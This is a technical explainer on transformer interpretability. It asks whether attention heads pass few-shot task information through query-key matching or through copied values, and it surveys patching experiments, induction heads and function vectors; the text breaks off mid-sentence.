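# Do attention heads carry in-context task information through query-key matching or through the values they copy?

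## How an attention head chooses where to read and what to copy

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task presented only in its prompt. Users usually elicit it with few-shot prompting, in which they write several demonstrations, each an input followed by its answer, and then a test input without an answer. The model's weights don't change, so the demonstrations can only have an effect while the model processes that prompt.

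*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives an example with invented labels. A line about cold soup and a rude waiter is followed by an arrow and the label "bar". A line about an evening with old friends is labeled "foo". After a dozen such lines, the prompt ends with "I would not go back to that place" and an arrow, and the model answers "bar". Nothing in the model's training text ties "bar" to complaints, so the pairing has to come from the demonstrations.

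Some part of the model must therefore carry information from the demonstrations to the place where the model produces its answer. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, attention heads do this, since no other part moves information from one place in the text to another. The demonstrations can affect a head's output by changing where the head reads or what it copies from there. Either change can produce the right answer, and telling them apart requires some technical tools.

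### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream: it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer contains an attention block, which can draw on earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. In the notation of Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, the stream $z$ at position $k$ after layer $l$ is

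$$z_k^{l} = z_k^{l-1} + a_k^{l} + m_k^{l}$$

where $a$ is the attention block's contribution and $m$ the MLP's. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and from these it computes the probability of each possible next token. In a few-shot prompt that final position is the answer position.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Qwen3-4B, one of the models Gao and Gao study, has 32 of them in each of its 36 layers. The block is usually described as passing all the heads' results together through one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the stream, which makes it sensible to study one head at a time.

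### What a single head computes

From the residual stream $x_j$ at position $j$, a head computes three shorter vectors with three learned matrices: a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. To produce its output at position $t$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at every position up to $t$, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights:

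$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, each passed through an output matrix $W_O$ that maps it back to the size of the residual stream:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, W_O v_j$$

Because the attention weights sum to one, more weight on one position leaves less for the others. Even when no key matches the query, the weights must still sum to one, and the head often puts the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

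Of the four matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what each position contributes. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the head into a query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an output-value circuit, which determines how a token affects the output if the head attends to it. They justify the split by imagining running the model twice, the second time with every attention weight frozen at its value from the first run. In a model with only attention layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from computing the attention weights.

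The split also limits what a single head can do, as Elhage and colleagues observed in one-layer models. A head copies the same information from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at", and only the attention weight on "keep" can differ. A single head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

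In larger models, either the query-key or the output-value circuit can do nearly all of a head's task-specific computation. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". They broke its attention score down into pairs of interpretable query and key features. The leading pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The output-value circuit only copied the line break, so the rhyme was handled entirely by query-key matching.

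Analysing only what a head copies does not explain why it read one word rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found this limitation in their own earlier method, which froze the attention weights. Their prompt describes visits to Aunt Sally and ends after a second "Aunt". The earlier method showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sally" because it had copied "Sally", but not why it had read that word. When they also analysed the attention scores, they found that the heads responded to a feature marking the names of aunts and uncles. Removing this feature from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the heads, without changing those heads' values, was enough to make the model answer with generic aunt names instead.

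### Two routes to the same output

The difficulty appears even in a head that has two positions to read from and whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. If the keys are +0.69 and −0.69 and the query is +1, the scores are +0.69 and −0.69, their exponentials are 2 and 0.5, and the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the values, after the output matrix, are +1 and −1, so that a positive output favours "foo" and a negative one favours "bar". The output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

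| Attention weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | +1, −1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | +1, −1 | −0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | −1, +1 | −0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | −1, +1 | 0.6 |

Swapping the attention weights, either by setting the query to −1 or by swapping the two keys, changes the output to −0.6. Swapping the values gives the same result, so the output alone doesn't show which change produced it. The same ambiguity affects function vectors, which are the summed outputs of a few heads and make a model do a task when researchers add them to a prompt without demonstrations. Either kind of change could have shaped a function vector.

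It helps to have names for the two possibilities. The matching route is the part of a change in a head's output that comes from changed attention weights, and so from queries and keys. The content route is the part that comes from changed values. Writing $u_j$ for $W_O v_j$, and $\Delta$ for the difference between two prompts with the same number of tokens, the change in output is exactly

$$\Delta o = \sum_j \Delta\alpha_j\, u_j + \sum_j \alpha_j\, \Delta u_j + \sum_j \Delta\alpha_j\, \Delta u_j$$

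The first sum is the matching route, and the second is the content route. The third is an interaction that can't be attributed to either route alone, and it can be large. In the last row of the table, each exchange by itself would lower the output by 1.2, but making both leaves the output unchanged because the interaction adds 2.4.

Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, apply the same algebra to models that take both images and text. They compare a prompt that contains demonstrations with one that has only the test input, which adds a fourth term for what the head copies directly from the demonstration tokens. This term is also a product of weights and values, but the shorter prompt has no counterpart to subtract from it, so the term alone is not evidence for either route. Comparing two prompts of equal length avoids this problem.

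A change in either the attention weights or the values can also leave a head's output the same for reasons that have little to do with the task. If both values in the example were +1, the output would be 1 whatever the weights. Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, prove more generally that a small change to a query affects a head's output only through the differences among the representations the head attends to, so it has no effect where these are identical. A large change in attention weights is therefore poor evidence for the matching route unless the positions involved hold different values. Similarly, if both weights in the example were 0.5, exchanging the two values would not change the output.

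### How one head's output becomes another head's key

Heads in later layers compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already includes the output of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition by which of the three vectors the earlier output enters. Q- and K-composition change where the later head reads, while V-composition changes what it copies. Two heads joined by V-composition act like a single "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of the two original patterns. In the small two-layer model they studied, only K-composition was significant. It produced induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current token and copy what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how an earlier head first copies information about each token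 to the position after it.

K-composition can make an attention pattern look senseless. Luger and colleagues found a head that, in a text about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and had written features for Zambia into the residual stream at the "a". The later head's keys picked up those features, not the word "a" itself. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08, because this head responds to places that do not belong together.

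Gao and Gao describe a chain of this kind in few-shot prompts. Heads in the middle layers read a demonstration's sentence and write its class, such as complaint or compliment, into the residual stream at the label token, the token that holds the demonstration's answer. Heads in later layers use that class as a key, which they match against the class of the test input. The model as a whole therefore uses both routes, copying the class in one step and matching on it in the next. In such a case, we can only say which route a particular head, or group of heads, uses at a particular step.

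### Patching and ablation

Patching means replacing an activation in one run of a model with the same activation from another run, to see what effect it has. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how much the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. The researcher repeats this for every activation of interest. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the activation carries some information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the test can detect. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate activations that carry the language of the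 text, but not those that carry the landmark. For in-context learning, researchers often use twin prompts, which match token for token except in one chosen span.

The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which puts activations from a working prompt into a broken one to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, from noising, which does the reverse to test whether the behaviour depends on them. The two can give very different answers about which route matters. Suppose that on an uninformative prompt the two-position head has weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and values of 0 and 0. Restoring only the weights or only the values gives an output of 0, while restoring both gives 0.6. Noising the working prompt with either the weights or the values from the uninformative one takes the output from 0.6 to 0. A researcher who only denoised each route separately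 would conclude that neither mattered, and one who only noised would attribute the whole effect to each.

Ablation removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or, in mean ablation, with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. The resulting drop in performance shows how much the model relied on the head. Gao and Gao measure it as the fall in the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model rates the correct label about seven times as probable as the wrong one. Ablation tends to understate a head's importance because backup heads can take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup heads make up for about 70% of the loss. Ablating the output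 removes the effects of the head's attention weights and values together, so it cannot show whether task information came through query-key matching or the copied values.

Patching can separate query-key matching from value copying if it replaces only part of a head's computation. One can replace the attention weights with those from another run and keep the current values, or replace the values and keep the current weights. This is harder in some recent models because their heads share keys. In Qwen3-4B, the 32 heads of a layer share eight sets of keys and values, so replacing one set of keys affects four heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, avoids this by recomputing one head's scores with the other run's keys while the other heads keep the original keys.

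The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, patches attention weights and values separately in every head of GPT-2 small, an older 12-layer model. The task involves no demonstrations. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to the shops, John gives the bag to somebody, and the model should continue with "Mary". In the paired prompt, Mary gives the bag instead. The tutorial uses only eight prompts, so it is more an illustration than a measurement, but the heads separate cleanly. Three heads in layers 3 to 6 and three in layers 9 to 11 matter through their attention weights, while the heads that matter in layers 7 and 8 do so through their values. For each head, the two separate effects add up to roughly the effect of patching its whole output, as expected if most of the change comes from either the weights or the values and their interaction is small.

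The proposed explanation links the three groups by composition and agrees with a much more rigorous earlier study of the same task. The early heads detect that a name has occurred before, and the middle heads copy this information to the final position. The late heads compute their queries from it there, which makes them avoid the repeated name, attend to the other one, and copy it as the answer.

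## What each account claims and what it predicts

Researchers have proposed three accounts of how attention heads at the answer position read from the demonstrations. On the matching account, a head compares the test input with each demonstration and copies the answers of those that resemble it. On the content account, the values at each demonstration already describe the task, and the head pools them regardless of the test input. On the mixed account, the values also describe the task, but query-key matching determines how much weight the head gives each demonstration.

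### Matching: find similar demonstrations and copy their answers

The matching account starts from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues use repeated sequences of random tokens to find these heads, and call their two steps prefix matching and copying. To continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat", an induction head needs a key at "sat" that records that "cat" came before it, while the value only needs to record "sat".

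An experiment on the architecture supports this role for the keys. A one-layer transformer normally can't form induction heads, because it has no earlier head to bring "cat" to the position of "sat". Olsson and colleagues therefore let each head blend every key with the key one position earlier:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $s$ somewhere between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models showed the sharp improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. "In-context learning" here means predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens early in it, which is a broader ability than following demonstrations.

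The test input in a few-shot prompt is usually new, so looking for exact repeats rarely helps. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models match more loosely, finding something similar and copying what followed it. Their best example for few-shot prompts is a head in a 13-billion-parameter model, which they tested on lines such as "March snake: 0", "June grape: 1", "purple frog: 2" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. From the colons, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had attended equally to all the earlier numbers.

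That result comes from one head on one kind of puzzle. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models, and they call their evidence for those models correlational.

### The matching rule in linear and softmax attention

Theorists have worked out the matching account exactly for a simpler problem. Each demonstration is a vector $x_i$ paired with a number $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and the hidden vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt. Given a test input $x$, a single head without the softmax step ("linear attention") can predict

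$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The inner product $x_i^\top x$ is large when the test input points in the same direction as the demonstration's input, so similar demonstrations count for more. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the demonstrations are $(1,0)$ with answer 3 and $(0,1)$ with answer −1. For the test input $(1,0)$ the prediction is 3. For $(0.5, 0.5)$ it is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The values are the same in both cases, and only the attention scores differ.

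Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, give attention matrices that implement one step of gradient descent. Each token holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$. The query and key matrices keep only the $x$ part, and the value matrix keeps only the $y$ part and multiplies it by the step size $\eta$. They prove that when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, this rule gives the lowest training loss that one layer of linear attention can reach. Under some conditions, the same holds even if the $y_i$ come from a nonlinear function, probably because the architecture can't exploit anything more complicated.

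Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues introduced this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) and found that trained linear-attention layers closely matched it. They interpret it as learning by one step of gradient descent. If a linear model starts at $w = 0$ and takes one such step on the squared error over the demonstrations, its new weights are $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and its prediction $w_1^\top x$ is the rule above.

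On this reading, the rule is ambiguous. We can group its sum as $\sum_i y_i (x_i^\top x)$, which compares the test input with each demonstration, or as $(\sum_i y_i x_i)^\top x$, which first summarises the task in $w_1$ and then applies $w_1$ to the test input. The two are equal, so we can't tell from a model's predictions which one it computes. But in Mahankali and colleagues' construction, the values hold only the answers and $w_1$ never appears in the residual stream, so the head works by matching.

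Real models use softmax attention. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, derive the corresponding rule for classification, where $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the demonstration's class and 0 elsewhere. For inputs of length one, the score for each class is

$$c_\eta\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{c_\sigma x_i^\top x/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_i e^{c_\sigma x_i^\top x/\sqrt{D}}}$$

where $D$ is the size of a token vector and training sets the two constants. The fraction is an average of the labels weighted by similarity. A larger $c_\sigma$ concentrates the weight on the nearest demonstrations, and $c_\eta$ scales the result. To write this as a task summary applied to the test input, as with $w_1$, one would need an infinitely long summary vector. Statisticians have used weighted averages of this type since 1964 under the name Nadaraya-Watson estimation, as *Interpretable Tabular Foundation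 Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out. The function that measures similarity is called a kernel.

Dragutinović and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on points on a sphere, each labelled by the nearest of several hidden prototypes. The models used the predicted rules, and softmax attention performed better than linear attention on the harder versions of the task. Each model had one head, and each token already combined an input with its label, so the experiment shows what a head can learn under favourable conditions.

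Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, looked for the same behaviour in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, on a sentiment task. They averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighting each label by the attention a head had put on that demonstration. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, this average agreed with the model's prediction in up to 89.2% of cases and gave the correct label in up to 86.4%, compared with 89.6% for the full model. But they changed nothing inside the model, so the agreement doesn't show that the model relied on those heads. They also acknowledge that kernel regression can't explain why the order of demonstrations matters, or why models often cope with random labels.

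Gao and Gao give the most detailed current version of the matching account, describing a chain of heads that ends by matching on the class stored at each label token. Yu and Ananiadou earlier traced the preference for recent labels to query-key similarity.

With matching in this form, a head can only copy answers that are in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the model should answer "Yellow", a word that appears in none of the demonstrations. Information about the task, in this case that the answer is the colour of the input, has to reach the answer position so that the model can combine it with what it learned about corn in training.

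### Content: pool what each demonstration says about the task

On the content account, that information is already in the values. Suppose the value at each label token, after the output matrix, is $u_i = r + e_i$, where $r$ describes the rule and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to demonstration $i$. If the head puts a total weight $a$ on the label tokens, its output contains

$$\sum_i \alpha_i u_i = a\,r + \sum_i \alpha_i e_i$$

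Moving attention from one demonstration to another does not change the term $a\,r$. The queries and keys still have to direct the head to the label tokens and away from the attention sink, but they don't need to compare the test input with anything. Later layers then apply the rule to the test input.

The main support for this account comes from 2023, when two groups independently extracted vectors that made a model do a task. They used models that are now several generations old, including GPT-J, Llama 1 and Llama 2.

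Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations followed by a dummy test input, such as "Plum →", and saved the whole residual stream at the last arrow, the answer position, after some middle layer. They called this saved stream a task vector. They then ran the model on a different input with no demonstrations, "Corn →", and overwrote the stream at the arrow with the task vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting, while the models without the patch reached only 10–20%.

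In a further test, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in the task vector for another. With demonstrations of the present-to-past task and a vector for turning verbs into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The vector could therefore override demonstrations the model could still attend to. They acknowledged that they had not explained how the model forms the vector.

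Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, narrowed the search to attention heads. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and average each head's output at the answer position.
2. Shuffle the labels in the prompts so that they no longer show the task. Patch one head's average into such a prompt and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
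3. Repeat this for every head and every task, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. For GPT-J they kept 10 of 448.
4. Add up those heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.

They then added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. The results below are averages over six tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, and include only test inputs that the model answered correctly when given ten demonstrations.

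| Model | Prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | No demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. Given a sentence that began 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time on its own and 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector doesn't contain the answer and that later layers have to compute it.

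*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracts function vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and concludes that they capture much the same information as task vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chooses the heads without patching, by ranking them on how much their output in task prompts differs from their average output in general text. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads matter more for in-context learning than induction heads do.

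### Mixed: matching decides which demonstrations count

Demonstrations often differ in how clearly they show the rule, but the formula for the content account assumed that they are all equally clear. In a prompt about past tenses, "go → went" clearly shows the task, while "put → put" could also mean that the task is to copy the word. A head that weights both equally gets a less clear description of the task than one that gives more weight to "go → went", and only the head's queries and keys can set those weights.

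Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this account in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. They found that a prompt's function vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors contributed by its individual demonstrations, and they argue that attention sets the weights. A demonstration gets more weight if it helps to identify the task, whereas in an induction head or the linear-attention rule it gets more weight if its input resembles the test input. The same demonstrations could therefore dominate for every test input under this account. Wang and colleagues show that a simple theoretical model with softmax attention and a fixed list of possible tasks behaves this way.

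For a key to mark a demonstration as informative, it may need to reflect what the other demonstrations have left open. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found that information flows from earlier demonstrations into the representation of later ones, which they call contextualization. On five tasks, they cut the connections between demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, so that it had to process each demonstration alone before combining them. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but fell below 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities. So the simplest content account, in which each demonstration supplies its description independently, isn't enough for those two tasks. Since the intervention removed keys and values together, it doesn't show whether contextualization matters because it changes where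 later heads read or what they copy.

### Why a function vector does not settle the matter

Function vectors cannot by themselves decide between the two accounts, though they look like strong evidence for the content account. They are sums of head outputs, and a head can produce the same output in either way. Let $p$ be a vector that describes "give the past tense" and $c$ one that describes "copy the word". If one label token has the value $p$ and another has $c$, a head with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 outputs $0.9p + 0.1c$, and query-key matching has picked out the task. If both label tokens already have the value $0.9p + 0.1c$, a head with equal weights gives the same output without any such selection. Adding the resulting vector to a new prompt would have the same effect in both cases.

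The method of choosing the heads doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either. Todd and colleagues patched the heads' complete outputs into the shuffled prompts, which restored the effects of the attention weights and the values together. They found that the chosen heads attend mostly to label tokens, but this would be true both of a head that pools all the labels and of one that selects matching labels.

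Averaging also hides any dependence on the test input. A pure matching head might copy "foo" for half the test inputs and "bar" for the other half. Its average output would be an equal blend of the two labels, which is the same for every test input even though the head's actual output varies with the input. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate function vector for each prompt. Hendel and colleagues' dummy input is also better in this respect, since a vector made with "Plum" works for "Corn". However, they replaced the entire residual stream at that position, so their result doesn't isolate any head's contribution.

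It is also not certain what an injected vector does in the new prompt. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, suggest that it acts as a single demonstration, made by adding up the original ones, and that the model treats it like any other demonstration. If so, the later layers could still be applying something like the linear-attention rule, with only one demonstration to match against.

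With one demonstration $(x', y')$, the linear-attention rule predicts $y'(x'^\top x)$, so every possible answer is a multiple of $y'$. The rule therefore can't send $a$ to $b$ and also $b$ to $a$ unless the two are equal or exact opposites. To test this, Dong and colleagues used tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b". In a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the task vector for changing lower to upper case reached 91% accuracy, and the one for the reverse reached 99%. For the two-way task, the task vector reached 55%, while ordinary prompting with ten demonstrations reached 100%.

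The letter-case result fits the prediction well. Other results are harder to interpret because the model performed poorly on the two-way task even with all its demonstrations. For English and French, accuracy with ordinary prompting fell from 83% in one direction to 54% in both, and accuracy with the task vector fell from 84% to 35%. The theory also comes from linear attention, and a task vector might fail on two-way tasks for some other reason. Still, the result shows that successful injection is compatible with matching in later layers.

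### Three things called task information

Part of the disagreement comes from using "task information" to mean different things. In the prompt with invented labels, it can mean the rule (complaints get "bar" and compliments get "foo"), the set of possible answers ("foo" and "bar"), or the class of one demonstration (the line about cold soup is a complaint). Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reverses the rule but doesn't change the set of answers or the class of any sentence.

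A vector that encodes only the set of possible answers can easily be mistaken for one that encodes the rule. When Todd and colleagues converted function vectors directly into words, the vector for capital cities gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for past tenses gave "received" and "changed". The capital-city vector may only make the model name a city, and the model may then pick the one it associates with the test input. To check this, they built new vectors that gave the same top 100 words as the originals and tested them on prompts without demonstrations.

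| Task | Original vector | Vector rebuilt from its top 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% |

The list of words was nearly useless for antonyms and capitalisation, so the original vectors must contain more than that list. For capital cities, the list reproduced most of the effect. Someone who tests only country-capital prompts could therefore mistake information about the set of answers for information about the rule.

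Bakalova and colleagues similarly distinguish specific tokens, the relationship between input and answer, and the general type of the inputs or answers. They replaced the keys and values that the answer position reads at the demonstrations' answers. The model still performed the task when the replacements came from other demonstrations of it, but performance largely collapsed when they came from demonstrations with arbitrary inputs or answers. This suggests that, at least on their five tasks, the answer position receives information about the relationship rather than about particular words. The experiment doesn't separate query-key matching from the copying of values, because they changed the keys and values together.

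In Gao and Gao's account, the key encodes a demonstration's class ("complaint") and the value encodes its label ("bar"). Neither contains the rule linking them, which is represented only by their occurring at the same label token. Finding class information in the keys therefore supplies something the matching account needs, but it doesn't reveal a description of the task in the content account's sense.

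### What should happen when only one part changes

We can compare the accounts by taking a working prompt and replacing only the queries, the keys or the values that a group of heads uses at the answer position. The result depends on where the replacements come from, so each row of the table lists their source.

| Replaced alone | Matching | Content | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, from a prompt with a different test input | The head reads other labels, and the answer suits the new input | No change | Little change, unless the test input helps to show which demonstrations are informative |
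| Keys, from demonstrations whose inputs belong to another class | The head copies the wrong labels | No change | Some demonstrations gain weight and others lose it, which matters if they differ in how clearly they show the task |
| Values, from other demonstrations of the same task | The head copies whatever labels now stand at the matching positions | No change | Little change, if the new demonstrations are equally clear |
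| Values, from demonstrations of another task | The head copies the other task's labels | The output describes the other task | The output describes the other task, with the original attention weights |

All three accounts predict a change in the last row. A changed answer after replacing the values is not enough to support the content account, because a matching head also copies values. Using replacement values from the same task is more informative because, with two labels in random order, a matching head would be right only about half the time, while a pooling head should perform as before.

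"No change" in the content column assumes that the head's total attention on the label tokens stays the same. If new queries or keys shift that attention to the first token, the description of the task weakens under every account. Researchers therefore need to check the total attention on the demonstrations as well as how the head divides it among them.

The first row changes only the test input. If the query comes from a prompt with different demonstrations, it can also carry information about them, because earlier layers have already brought that information to the answer position. On the mixed account, this information could make the head attend more to one demonstration than another. Replacing keys in many layers at once calls for the same caution, because composition can carry the difference into later heads' values. The predictions hold for the heads whose vectors the researcher replaces,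 when those heads' other inputs stay fixed.

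## Choosing prompts, heads and controls

These predictions assume that only one thing changes at a time. Whether this holds depends on which prompts the researcher compares and which heads and positions they patch. Even a carefully planned patch can produce a large effect for the wrong reason, or no effect when the head matters, so controls are as important as the patch.

### Prompts that differ in one respect

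Suppose a prompt labels sentences about animals "foo" and sentences about food "bar", and every word in it is one token. The table shows five ways to change the prompt.

| Version | Demonstrations | Test input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The owl slept → foo; The bread rose → bar; The fox ran → foo; The soup cooled → bar | The horse drank | foo |
| Labels exchanged | The owl slept → bar; The bread rose → foo; The fox ran → bar; The soup cooled → foo | The horse drank | bar |
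| One demonstration's class changed | The cake burned → foo; the rest as in the original | The horse drank | foo, with weaker support |
| Another sentence of the same class | The cat slept → foo; the rest as in the original | The horse drank | foo |
| Different test input | As in the original | The cheese melted | bar |
| Mostly ambiguous | The owl slept → foo; The bread rises → bar; The fox runs → foo; The soup cools → bar | The cheese melted | bar |

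Swapping the labels reverses the rule but changes only the label tokens, so comparing the two prompts shows where the model stores the labels' identities and how it uses them. This comparison alone can't separate the content account from the matching account, because a description of the rule would change along with the labels.

Changing one demonstration's class leaves all the label tokens unchanged, but the first "foo" now follows a sentence about food. If patching the activations at that "foo" changes the answer, earlier heads must have written information about the sentence there, since the token is the same in both prompts.

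The heads' output could encode the sentence's class or just some of its words. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length distinguishes the two. When Gao and Gao did this in Qwen3-4B, the margin moved by 0.08 nats, compared with 2.87 nats when they changed the class.

Changing only the test input is the cleanest way to look for query-key matching. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values at the demonstrations, which come before the test input, are the same in both prompts. If a head retrieves something different from the demonstrations, its attention weights must have changed.

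In the last row, most of the demonstrations fit two rules. The labels for "The owl slept", "The bread rises" and "The soup cools" would also be correct if "foo" meant past tense and "bar" meant present tense. Only "The fox runs" rules out the tense rule. The test input, "The cheese melted", shares neither its topic nor its tense with the fox sentence. A head that attends mostly to the fox sentence is therefore picking out the informative demonstration, as the mixed account predicts, rather than the one most like the test input.

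Wang and colleagues build prompts of this kind from more natural tasks. Besides past tenses, they use English-French translation with words such as "menu", which are spelled the same in both languages. They include about two ambiguous demonstrations for each clear one, which makes the task uncertain but still identifiable. They also test two orders of demonstrations, because function-vector heads tend to favour later ones regardless of their content.

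Replacements should keep the number of tokens the same. Otherwise everything after the change moves to a new position, which alone can shift attention. Wang and colleagues replace a demonstration only with one that has the same number of tokens, counting both input and answer.

With meaningful labels, such as "animal" for sentences about animals, the model could do well without learning anything from how the demonstrations pair sentences with labels. Gao and Gao measured this by running each prompt twice, once with meaningful labels the right way round and once with them exchanged. In Qwen3-4B, the average margin in favour of the label that the demonstrations call for was 5.40 nats in the first case and 0.35 in the second. If $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows the meaning of the words, then

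$$R + P = 5.40, \qquad R - P = 0.35$$

which gives about 2.9 nats for $R$ and 2.5 for $P$. Almost half of the margin with natural labels came from what the words mean.

A real experiment also needs more demonstrations than my table suggests is enough to state the rule.

Gao and Gao found that the model gave the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

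Patching between prompts for different tasks also needs a control patch from another prompt for the same task as the target. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that ask the model to add or subtract clock times. Ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats. Restoring the original output of the most important head at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Moving that head's state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt made the addition prompt's answer more likely, by 1.209 nats, but a patch from a prompt with the same operation as the target had a slightly larger effect, 1.338 nats. The head was therefore carrying something about the prompt in general rather than addition specifically. In a few-shot experiment, the equivalent control is a patch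 from other demonstrations of the same task.

### Selecting the heads

Researchers usually score all the heads in a model and study the highest-scoring ones. For in-context learning, the two usual scores are the function-vector score and the induction score.

The function-vector score is the quantity that Todd and colleagues used to choose their heads. With $\tilde p$ for a prompt with shuffled labels, $y$ for the correct answer and $\bar a$ for head $a$'s average output on intact prompts, it is

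$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

The induction score involves no task at all. The researcher gives the model 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, followed by the same 50 again, $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$. The score adds up the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first,

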